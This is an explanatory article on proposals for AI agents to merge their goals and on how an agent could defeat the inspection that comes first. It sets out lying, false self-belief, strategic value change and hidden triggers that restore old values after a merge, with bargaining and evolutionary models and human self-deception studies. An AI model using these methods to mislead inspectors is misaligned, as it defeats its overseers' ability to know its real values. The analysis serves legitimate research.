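# Self-deception and self-modification of values as ways to defeat inspection before AI agents merge their goals

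## What a merge of goals is and what the inspection before it must establish

A merge of goals is a proposed way for two powerful AI agents to settle a conflict without fighting. The two would replace themselves with, or turn themselves into, a single agent that pursues an agreed mix of their goals. The idea developed in online discussions of decision theory and advanced AI in the late 2000s.

Each agent has good reason to inspect the other before merging, since it will be committing itself partly to the other's goals. An inspection examines the other agent's code, internal state, behaviour or answers to establish what it values. But an agent that expects an inspection can prepare for it, most obviously by lying. An agent able to alter its own mind could also make itself believe a false account of its own values, actually adopt different values, or adopt them along with a hidden mechanism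 that later restores the old ones.

### The proposal

In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, the programmer and cryptographer Wei Dai compared two ways for corporations to cooperate (Dai, 2008). If they trade, they spend money on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging reduces these losses but adds the permanent expense of keeping managers loyal to owners. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid that expense by creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. (A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.) Dai thought whole societies of AIs might merge this way until only one remained.

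The blogger Scott Alexander described the same deal as a "values handshake" in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay of April 2018 that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) also carried. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would waste resources on both sides and could leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and the loser might wreck everything out of spite. Fighting is also pointless if both AIs can predict who would win. So they merge, and weight each goal by its AI's chance of winning. If the paperclip AI would win with probability 60%, the merged agent pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60/40 mix. Alexander preferred this to a treaty that splits the universe in half, because a merged agent can put each resource to whichever use suits it best.

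Written out, the merged agent maximises

W = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

where U_A and U_B are the utility functions of agents A and B, and w, a number between 0 and 1, is A's weight. In Alexander's example w = 0.6. The weight means something only once the agents have fixed a common scale. Doubling every number in U_A changes nothing about what A would choose, yet it doubles A's pull on W.

A 60/40 weighting need not produce a 60/40 universe. Let x be the share of the universe that becomes paperclips, and suppose each agent counts only its own items, so that U_A = x and U_B = 1 − x. Then W = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is largest at x = 1. The merged agent therefore makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack agent gets nothing. The split can be 60/40 if each agent values each further item less than the one before. With logarithmic utilities, for instance, W = 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), which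 is largest at x = 0.6.

Within two months, Dai (2008) described a sharper form of this problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Dai imagined one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same all-or-nothing goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or taking half each. Suppose a merged agent would have an 80% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 78% chance of reaching the staple goal. With equal weights, the paperclip plan is worth 0.40, the staple plan 0.39, and a coin toss between them 0.395. The merged agent will therefore always choose paperclips, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, will refuse to merge. Adjusting w until the two plans tie doesn't help much, because the slightest new information about the odds would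 break the tie. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a standard utility maximiser and yet agree to merge into an agent that standard theory calls irrational. One solution is to hold the lottery before creating the merged agent. Both AIs give up their power, a lottery that both trust picks one of the two goals, and the new agent is then created with only that goal.

Differences in belief cause a similar failure. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to either of them, and the contents are worth 3. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 from trying one and doesn't try. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem supporting the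 weighted sum assumes that the parties share the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows more generally that when beliefs differ, an agent that serves both parties efficiently has to shift its priorities over time, depending on how well each party's beliefs predicted what the agent later observes. The other side's beliefs therefore matter to an inspector as well as its values.

All of this assumes that an AI has a utility function that someone could extract and add to another. Many readers of the proposal have doubted this. A neural network's preferences may be tangled up with everything else it has learned. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, uses utility functions to study how coherent the preferences of AIs are, but it starts by acknowledging that it remains unclear whether current AIs have meaningful values at all. Defenders have two answers. The merged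 agent could run both old networks, let each score an outcome, and add the scores, so that nobody has to write the function down. Or the two agents could negotiate in looser terms and build a successor whose values are a compromise. Both answers seem sound as defenses of the merge, but values that nobody can write down are harder to inspect.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, to consider what easy merging would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws to keep the peace. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would need no laws among themselves. Dai also worried that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not.

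### Why each side has to look inside the other

Two AIs that build a third one together still need to inspect each other's goals first. Dai's first message says that each would only have to verify during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed function, which "seems much easier" than proving what code an existing AI runs. That is true of the new AI, but the agreed function includes U_B, and A's only source for U_B is B. If B gives a false U_B, A will have agreed to the wrong function, even if the builders install it without error.

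Dai also considered a version with no third AI, in which the agents modify themselves to maximise the same combined function. Because the existing agents continue to run, somebody must check that each of them really made the change. Dai proposed a trusted third party for this, but then realised that the last two agents left in the world would have no third party to use.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI co-design a compromise successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both. The scenario treats the replacement as the tricky part of the deal, because each side has to check that the other goes through with it. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds cooperation between the two implausible, given their unequal power and the friction of negotiating. AIs that kept separate goals would still have to verify a deal. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* is a later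 scenario that changes some of the premises of *AI 2027*, for example by giving the leading American company close rivals. In it, three AIs divide space 50/25/25 and design an enforcer for their treaty, but they end up only fairly sure that the enforcer's goals include the deal.

The standard model of one agent reading another is program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which players submit computer programs and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* explains it with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players can take $1 or give the other $3. Taking the dollar leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with $1 each when they could have had $3. Now let each player submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects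 otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most $1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. It is fragile, because a stray space in the code breaks the match. A more robust program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two of these programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The paper also describes other pairs of designs that do the opposite of what one would expect, even with full view of each other's workings.

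Some evidence suggests that reading programs helps even in less perfect conditions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced the full source code with a partial clue about which program the opponent had submitted. Clearer clues supported more cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% with every identifier scrambled. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language model agents write programs for each other to read, and told some to deceive when it was to their advantage. The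 deceivers did not score much better than their opponents.

Those were short Python scripts, however. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that advanced AIs will be nearly as legible, and thinks they may be as messy and opaque to one another as human brains are. Even if they were perfectly legible, a merge would differ from a program game. In a program game, the code a player reads is the code that plays, and its past and future don't matter, whereas an agent about to merge may have rewritten itself the week before and may change again the week after.

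### Four things an inspector might read

Suppose B has only ever wanted thumbtacks but would like A to think it cares equally about thumbtacks and paperclips. Wanting only thumbtacks is B's original set of values, the one it held before it began to prepare, and the preparation is worthwhile only if it serves those values. Equal care for both is the front, meaning the different set of values that the inspection will find if the preparation works.

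An inspector could look at what B says, what B believes about itself, B's operating values (those that steer its choices at the time of the inspection), or what B will value later, if B or some part of it survives the merge. Methods of preparing for the inspection differ in how far down this list the deception extends.

| | What B says | What B believes about itself | Operating values | Later values |
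|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | front | original | original | original |
| False self-belief | front | front | original | original |
| Hidden trigger | front | front | front | original |
| Sincere change | front | front | front | front |

In an ordinary lie, B says it likes paperclips as much as thumbtacks while knowing it doesn't. An inspector who can compare B's statements with B's beliefs will catch the lie.

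If B has a false self-belief, it chooses as before but sincerely believes that its values are different. Suppose B's planner still ranks futures by thumbtacks alone, but B has altered the record it consults when asked about its goals. B now answers in good faith, so an inspector looking for signs of lying finds none. The inspector could still discover the thumbtack goal by studying the planner or by offering B a real choice between the two goods. Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a picture of oneself that matches one's own self-model "or its genuine intentions". Here B's self-model differs from its intentions, and A gets an accurate picture of only the self-model.

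In a sincere change, B rewrites its planner, and from then on it would trade a thumbtack for a paperclip on equal terms, even in secret. The values B presents are now the values it acts on. A has no false statement or belief to discover, only the fact that B once had different values and changed them because an inspection was coming.

A hidden trigger is a dormant mechanism that restores the original values after the merge. B rewrites the planner just as thoroughly, but first it leaves behind a routine that will restore the thumbtack ranking a year later, and it erases its own memory of doing so. The routine could also be outside B, for example in a relay station programmed to send the merged agent a doctored update. Leskelä points out that it would take a lot of effort to make sure that a newly transparent agent had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

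These methods all depend on the order of events. The first stage is private preparation, when B knows or guesses that an inspection is coming and can change itself and its surroundings unobserved. The second is the inspection, after which the two sides agree on the weights based on the results. The third is the merge, in which they give up their resources and their separate existence. The fourth is the aftermath, when the merged agent acts and A no longer exists as a separate party that could object. A can inspect only during the second stage, but the acts that matter most to it may happen in the first and the last.

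If B lies or holds a false belief about its own values, A can hope to find the original values by looking deeper, because they still steer B's choices. If B has sincerely changed its values or has a hidden trigger in place, even a perfect reading of its operating values shows only the values B wanted A to see, and the resulting report is true. Can an inspection that is honest and accurate about the present still mislead the agent that relies on it?

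## What an agent gains by changing its values before it is inspected

An accurate inspection can mislead in this way only if some agent is willing to rewrite its own values beforehand, and a well-known argument holds that a rational agent would refuse. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to reach a goal if its future versions still pursue it. Suppose an agent that wants only thumbtacks considers wanting paperclips instead. It can judge the switch only by how many thumbtacks will result. It would make fewer if it wanted paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

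Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. What it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it adopts one that gives every outcome the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent doesn't consider that its future self will act on the new utility function, so it is indifferent to changing it and may do so by accident. A "realistic" agent correctly predicts how its future self will behave and judges the result by its current utility function.

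Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that would let it set its own utility to the maximum forever. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because it would win fewer games once its utility no longer depended on winning.

The proof needs an assumption that fails in a merge, namely that nothing the agent observes depends on what it has done to itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly technical, and reasonable as long as the agent's insides are sealed off from its environment. An inspection breaks the seal. When another party reads the agent's values and then decides whether to merge and on what terms, rewriting those values affects what happens next in the world. A realistic agent with original values U₀ that is considering a front U₁ should now compare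 two quantities:

E[U₀ | it adopts U₁ and others see U₁] and E[U₀ | it keeps U₀ and others see U₀]

where E stands for the expected value. The first quantity includes a loss, because the agent's future self will no longer work for U₀, and possibly a gain, because others will treat it differently. If the gain is larger, the reasoning that normally protects a goal recommends giving it up.

### When a change of values pays

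Omohundro allowed for this exception. An agent that wants its threats to be believed might add a term to its utility function that "encourages revenge even if it is costly", and then show the new function to its opponent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that should cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function: the AI expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how other agents will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

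An agent that wants a merge and expects an inspection meets the second and third conditions, and whether it meets the first depends on the numbers. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would not meet the second condition, and an AI that nobody could inspect would not meet the third.

An agent can come under pressure to change its values merely because it is able to. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that you could cast on yourself before a first date or a criminal trial, and that everyone would recognise as forcing you to tell the truth. If such a spell existed, failing to cast it would look like an admission that you had something to hide. Similarly, an AI that could visibly adopt some of its partner's values, but hasn't, may look worse than one that never had the option.

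The new values need not resemble what the partner wants. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents that will want to hurt it. It openly changes its utility function so that it suffers enormously when green paperclips are created. Its enemies read the new values correctly and make green paperclips, so the universe ends up with more paperclips, which is what the AI originally wanted. The trick would fail against an enemy that knew the AI's history, since that enemy would look for a different way to hurt it. The changed AI also really does hate green paperclips, so it will use resources trying to prevent them.

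A sincere change can also turn out badly for the agent's original values. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by changing their values to weight both goods equally. Each expects this to produce more of its own good. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser ends up working to rid the universe of paperclips, even though it made both changes voluntarily and each was an improvement by the values it held at the time.

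To prevent this, the paperclip maximiser could have written a veto into its new values during the first change, so that it would never accept a further change that was worse by its original values. But an ally that saw the veto would have reason to worry, because the original goal would still limit how the agent could change, and the ally was supposed to get a partner that had given up that goal.

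### Bargaining over the weights

Agents that merge have to agree on how much weight each one's utility function gets, and bargaining based on those functions gives each agent a reason to have a different one. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an outcome based on the two parties' utility functions and what each would get if they failed to agree. In *Lying in negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong proved that every such rule is maximally vulnerable to lying. He assumes that Y knows X's true utility function, that X is honest, and that Y can claim any utility function it likes. Y can then get any outcome that X would reach under the rule with some possible partner, by claiming to have that partner's utility function. If they are dividing $100, for instance, Y might claim that it would rather have no deal than anything under $80.

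The theorem covers even a rule that picks one party at random and lets it decide everything, but under that rule Y has nothing to gain from lying about its favourite. Dai's lottery, which picks one of two goals before anyone builds the merged agent, resembles this rule. Armstrong suspects that only variants of the random rule remove the incentive to lie. These variants allow little gain from trade, and Armstrong thinks that, in general, the more a rule lets two parties gain from trade, the more a liar can take.

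Armstrong's suggested remedies include working out what the other party really values from its code, history and reactions, which is what an inspection before a merge attempts. Inspection can expose the lie, but Y can reach the same outcome by actually adopting the utility function it would have claimed to have. Y would have to live with its strange new values after an ordinary bargain, but not after a merge in which both agents hand over their resources and shut down. The merged agent will pursue the agreed mix of goals whether Y lied or sincerely changed, so the two options are equally good by Y's original values. They differ if the merge falls through, because only a liar would still have its old goal.

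How much Y can gain depends on what the other side would believe. Economists have studied a milder case, in which both parties clearly want more of the same good and can misrepresent only how much each extra unit is worth to them. They usually apply the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains compared with no deal.

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility from x units is √x, so each further unit is worth less to it than the one before. B's utility is simply the number of units it gets, 100 − x. The Nash solution maximises

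√x · (100 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − x = 2x, so A gets 33.3 units and B gets 66.7. A's utility function flattens out, which makes A cautious. It would accept a small certain share rather than risk getting nothing, so the rule gives it less. If A's utility were linear too, the product would be x(100 − x), and each would get 50.

A therefore gains 16.7 units by actually becoming linear. It still wants the same good and still prefers more of it to less, so the change does it no harm later, as long as it faces no gambles. The original A would much prefer a certain 50 units to a coin toss between 0 and 100, while the linear A would be equally happy with either. An inspector that suspected A of secretly wanting something else would find no such goal, because A doesn't have one.

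Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two risk-averse parties divide a single good, each does best to report the least curved utility function the rules permit, whatever the other reports. That function is a straight line in this case, so both report one and split the good equally.

The result depends on a ban on claiming to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, saw no reason why an agent willing to misrepresent itself would obey such a ban. Without it, B can get more than 66.7 units against the original A. Suppose B reports the utility function 1 − √(x/100), where x is still A's share. This function rises faster and faster as B's share grows. The Nash solution then gives A 25 units and B 75.

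B can't push A below 25 units, because the Nash solution guarantees each party at least half the utility it would get from having everything, measured by the utility function it reports. For A, √25 = 5 is half of √100 = 10. In Gómez's analysis, if both sides may report a love of risk, any share for A between 25 and 50 units can be an equilibrium, and whichever side can commit to its report first chooses which.

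The liar can do far better under Armstrong's theorem than Gómez's floor seems to allow, because the two make different assumptions about what the parties know. Everyone in Gómez's game knows that both parties want the good and prefer any amount of it to no deal, but Armstrong's liar can deny even that. Two AIs that had developed separately would know little about each other's preferences in advance, so Armstrong's assumption seems closer to the situation before a merge.

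When two parties bargain over several goods and neither knows the other's tastes, both can misrepresent which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that the outcome can still be quite reasonable. Sobel proved that, for the Nash solution and several others, parties that misrepresent their utility functions can reach an equilibrium with the same division they would get if they had equal budgets and bought the goods at market-clearing prices, each following its true preferences.

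Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proved a similar result for a rule that rescales every party's utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum. This rule is the closest in this literature to a merged agent that weights the parties equally. Sobel also gave conditions under which the game has no other equilibrium outcomes in strategies that don't randomise. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the analysis to larger groups and to goods that everyone shares.

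When both sides distort their preferences, they may still reach a sensible division. Armstrong's result concerns an honest party facing a liar that knows what it wants. An agent that expects the other side to distort its preferences therefore has another reason to distort its own.

### Visible preferences change how others act

In these bargains, a rule picks the outcome from the parties' utility functions. But an agent's preferences can also benefit it without such a rule, because others see them and adjust. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that this happens in almost every game of a broad class. In their evolutionary model, players act on preferences that may differ from their actual payoffs, and the players with the highest actual payoffs multiply. In a merge, actual payoffs correspond to original values and preferences to operating values.

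If a player's preferences depart slightly from its actual payoffs, its own behaviour changes, and so does the behaviour of opponents who see what it now wants. The change in its own behaviour has a negligible effect on its payoff, because the player was already at its best response, and small deviations from a best response barely lower the payoff. Heifetz and colleagues proved that the effect of the opponents' response is almost never negligible. Some departure, in one direction or the other, therefore leaves the player better off.

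Suppose, for example, that two competing firms, 1 and 2, produce q₁ and q₂ units at no cost, and the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. If each cares only about profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111. Now suppose firm 1 comes to value sales for their own sake, as if it received a bonus τ on top of the price for every unit sold. This bonus exists only in firm 1's preferences and isn't part of its profit.

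If firm 2 doesn't notice and goes on producing 1/3, firm 1 produces 1/3 + τ/2 and earns

1/9 − τ²/4

For a small τ the loss is tiny. If firm 2 does see the bonus, it expects firm 1 to flood the market and cuts its own output to (1 − τ)/3. Firm 1 produces (1 + 2τ)/3, and its profit is

(1 + 2τ)(1 − τ)/9 = 1/9 + τ/9 − 2τ²/9

The gain is now proportional to τ and the losses to τ², so the gain is larger when τ is small. The best bonus is τ = 1/4, which raises firm 1's profit to 0.125. If the same bonus were unseen, it would lower the profit to 0.095.

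Firm 2 can of course do the same. If both firms choose their bonuses with this in mind, each settles on τ = 1/5.

| Firm 1's bonus | Firm 2's bonus | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.071 | 0.124 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

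When both firms are distorted, each earns 0.080, less than the 0.111 each would earn if neither were. But a firm that dropped its distortion while its rival kept a bonus of 1/5 would earn only 0.071.

The theorem applies only to games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as a range of quantities or prices, and the equilibrium lies inside that range. When players choose from a short list of options, a slight change in preferences may not change anyone's choice, and the argument fails. The theorem is therefore more relevant to the terms of a merge, such as the continuous weight w, than to the decision to accept or refuse the merge.

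Heifetz and colleagues also point out that, by their result, a player in almost any such game gains by hiring someone with different preferences to play on its behalf. An agent that changes its values before an inspection is in effect delegating to its later self.

### How the accuracy of inspection matters

The gain in the duopoly comes entirely from being seen. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out what happens when players see each other's preferences in only some of their encounters. Their model assumes that the two products are not perfect substitutes, but the formula also holds for the duopoly above. If v is the share of encounters in which preferences are visible, the bonus that evolution favours is

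τ = 2v / (9 + v)

The bonus is 1/5 when preferences are always visible, about 0.105 when they are visible half the time, and about 0.022 when they are visible a tenth of the time. When preferences are never visible, the bonus is zero, and the firms that survive are those that want only profit.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reached the same conclusion in a more general setting. If players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only its own actions. A player then gains nothing by wanting something other than its actual payoff.

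A more accurate inspection makes lying less useful and makes sincerely changing values before the inspection more useful. An agent that expects no inspection has no reason to change its operating values, while an agent that expects a perfect one can't lie but knows that the other side will notice and respond to any change it makes. An honest and accurate inspection can therefore mislead, and its accuracy may be what made the change worthwhile.

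How much each inspection reveals may matter more than how often agents inspect each other. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences can destabilize otherwise stable outcomes, even if players rarely receive it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that an almost uninformative signal leaves strict equilibria stable, however often players receive it. (In a strict equilibrium, any player that deviates alone does worse.) If this carries over to AIs, a small chance of a complete inspection could be reason enough for an agent to change its values beforehand, while constant inspection that reveals almost nothing would not.

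Preferences that adapt to being seen leave both firms worse off in the duopoly, but they don't always have this effect. Dekel and colleagues also proved that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the duopoly, the efficient outcome for the firms is to share a monopoly's output and earn 0.125 each. The results differ because the firms could vary only one number, τ, while Dekel and colleagues allow every possible utility function.

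With that freedom, newcomers can invade an inefficient population by a method called the secret handshake. They behave like everyone else towards existing members, but recognise one another and cooperate among themselves. They spread because they do as well as existing members when the two groups interact, and better when they interact with each other. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, discusses this result and shows that it changes again if agents can commit to an action regardless of what they believe about the other player.

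AIs that can rewrite themselves have the freedom that Dekel and colleagues assume, which is a reason for optimism. Miller and colleagues are more pessimistic about very competitive environments. They imagine many barely surviving AIs, each of which gains resources by devoting more of its utility function to influencing the others and less to its original goal. Any AI that holds back dies out, so the survivors keep almost nothing of what they first wanted. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would fear that the others were secretly exceeding it. The disagreement is over whether the AIs can find and keep to a cooperative arrangement before competition erodes their goals. Neither model shows whether two AIs that will meet once and merge could do so.

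### Becoming a more acceptable partner

In the bargaining and duopoly examples, a change of values makes an agent harder to deal with. A merge can also reward an agent for becoming easier to deal with, because each side first has to decide whether it wants the other as a partner. Most of the evolutionary models leave this decision out and pair players at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) calls this approach incomplete because preferences help determine who pairs with whom, and the pairing in turn affects which preferences survive.

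Suppose B wants only thumbtacks and hopes to merge with A, which wants paperclips and is wary of partners that don't care about them. If B keeps its values, A accepts it with probability 0.3, and the merged agent then devotes 50 units of resources to thumbtacks. B can therefore expect 0.3 × 50 = 15 units for thumbtacks. If B changes its values to give A's goal half the weight, A accepts it with probability 0.9. Half of B's 50 units then go to paperclips, which leaves 25 for thumbtacks, so B can expect 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 units for thumbtacks. Under these invented numbers, an agent that cares only about thumbtacks should make itself care about paperclips too.

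The change benefits B here if it raises the chance of acceptance above 0.6, since 0.6 × 25 = 15, the amount B expects for thumbtacks without the change. B might do better with a smaller change. Suppose the probability of acceptance rises linearly from 0.3 with no weight on paperclips to 0.9 with half weight, and that B's 50 units always divide according to the weights. B's best choice is then a weight of 0.375 on paperclips, which gives a 0.75 probability of acceptance and leaves 31.25 units for thumbtacks, or about 23.4 in expectation. B would really value A's goal, but it would have chosen how much to value it by calculating what was best for thumbtacks.

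So far the example assumes that B gets nothing if A turns it down. Suppose instead that B would be left with r units of its own. An unchanged B would spend them all on thumbtacks, but a changed B would spend only half of them that way. The expected amounts become

15 + 0.7r for the unchanged B and 22.5 + 0.05r for the changed B

and the change pays only if r is less than about 11.5. With 20 units to fall back on, B should stay as it is and take its chances, since it can expect 29 units that way and only 23.5 if it changes. A strong agent with good alternatives therefore has less reason to alter itself than a weak one that badly needs the merge. That gives A something to look for, since it may be able to estimate B's alternatives even when it can't tell what B used to value.

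If A accepted B with probability 0.9 and all 50 units still went to thumbtacks, B could expect 45, twice what it gets by sincerely changing its values. To get that, B would have to pass the inspection, and its original values, or something it left behind to serve them, would have to control its share afterwards.

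## Believing one's own false account: the evolutionary theory of self-deception

An agent could pass an inspection while still guided by its original values if it were sincerely mistaken about them. Biologists and psychologists have studied a similar possibility in people for half a century.

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976, in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that self-deception evolved because it helps animals deceive others. Animals often deceive one another, so natural selection favours those that can spot deception. This in turn favours deceivers that don't know they are deceiving, because they can't give themselves away. Trivers therefore expected selection to make "some facts and motives unconscious". His later paper *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* includes "false narratives of intention" among the possible results. An AI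 that wanted to mislead an inspector without lying would need to believe a false account of its own intentions.

Trivers told Gareth Cook, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, that self-deception had seemed to challenge Darwinism, since it made no sense for selection to produce excellent sense organs and then distort the information they send to the conscious mind. The theory offered a solution, since selection could favor the distortion if it helps people fool others.

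### How self-deception could help a deceiver

Trivers developed the theory with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), which argues that self-deception evolved because it removes the cues, such as fidgeting, that can give a conscious liar away. It also saves mental effort, because a liar has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story. And if others discover the falsehood, they may punish an honest mistake less harshly than a deliberate lie. Von Hippel and Trivers also think that people who overrate themselves gain many social advantages by showing more confidence than they have reason to.

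To deceive themselves, a person has to know the truth as the deceiver and not know it as the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that this is possible because different parts of a mind can hold different information. Someone can lose conscious access to a memory that remains stored unconsciously, or sincerely report one attitude towards a group of people while unconsciously holding another. Automatic processes may also respond to facts that slower, controlled thinking leaves out.

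Von Hippel and Trivers accept that self-deception has drawbacks, and Trivers gave Cook some examples. During take-off, the pilot of an Air Florida flight that crashed outside Washington explained away the danger signs the co-pilot was pointing out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in Trivers's view, American planners made no rational preparation for what would follow the fall of Baghdad, because preparing would have drawn attention to costs they wanted to play down. Trivers thinks self-deception may do a group more harm than good, even when it benefits the person who practises it.

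It is also unclear how hiding a valuable truth from oneself could be useful, because a person can't act on a truth they don't know. Some psychologists answer that the ignorance is temporary, and they expect the truth to return to mind once the deception has worked. They also expect people to deceive themselves more when the listener is harder to fool. In their experiments, low-status people kept information from themselves when they had a motive to deceive someone of high status, but not when the listener was an equal. An AI could do the same by giving itself a false belief that lapses after the merge.

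### Experiments on persuasion

Direct tests of the theory came much later. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) measured how people gathered information for a persuasive task. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes the design. The researchers asked 306 online participants to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark, and promised a bonus for a persuasive one. Some had to present Mark as likable, some had to present him as unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. All of them could watch a series of short videos about Mark and stop whenever they liked. For some, the early videos showed Mark doing good things, such as returning a wallet, and the later ones showed him catcalling or punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

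Among participants paid to make Mark likable, those who saw the good behaviour first stopped watching sooner than those who saw the bad behaviour first. They also came to like Mark more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The pattern reversed among those paid to make Mark unlikable. So people gathered evidence selectively, convinced themselves and then convinced others, as Trivers had expected. But the participants who stopped early may never have learned about Mark's worst behaviour, in which case they had no knowledge of it to hide.

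Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found the same sequence in people's beliefs about their own test performance. Participants who expected to have to persuade others that they had done well were more likely to overestimate their results. When they could look for feedback, they searched in a way that produced more good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive. Von Hippel worked on both studies, but other researchers have reached similar results.

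In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) had 288 people take a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they would meet "employers" and could earn 15 euros by convincing one that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and an honest estimate improved their chance of winning a prize. Half of all participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. Those told about the employers averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%.

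The difference was small, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). When Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people, the difference was slightly larger, at 5 percentage points. It was greater among participants who thought that confidence would help them persuade. The researchers found no sign that people had raised their estimates to feel less guilty about lying.

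To test whether confidence persuades, the experimenters gave each participant a hint about their result that was right 75% of the time. Some people therefore became more confident purely by luck. At the meeting, each participant said in one sentence how likely they were to be in the top two, and the employer watched them for a few more seconds. Each percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. This was partly because more confident people made bolder claims, but employers also seemed to respond to how people delivered the claim.

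Experienced debaters also show this bias. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, and they gave their side a better chance of winning the parallel debates in other rooms. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Overall, the effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times as large. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also received higher scores.

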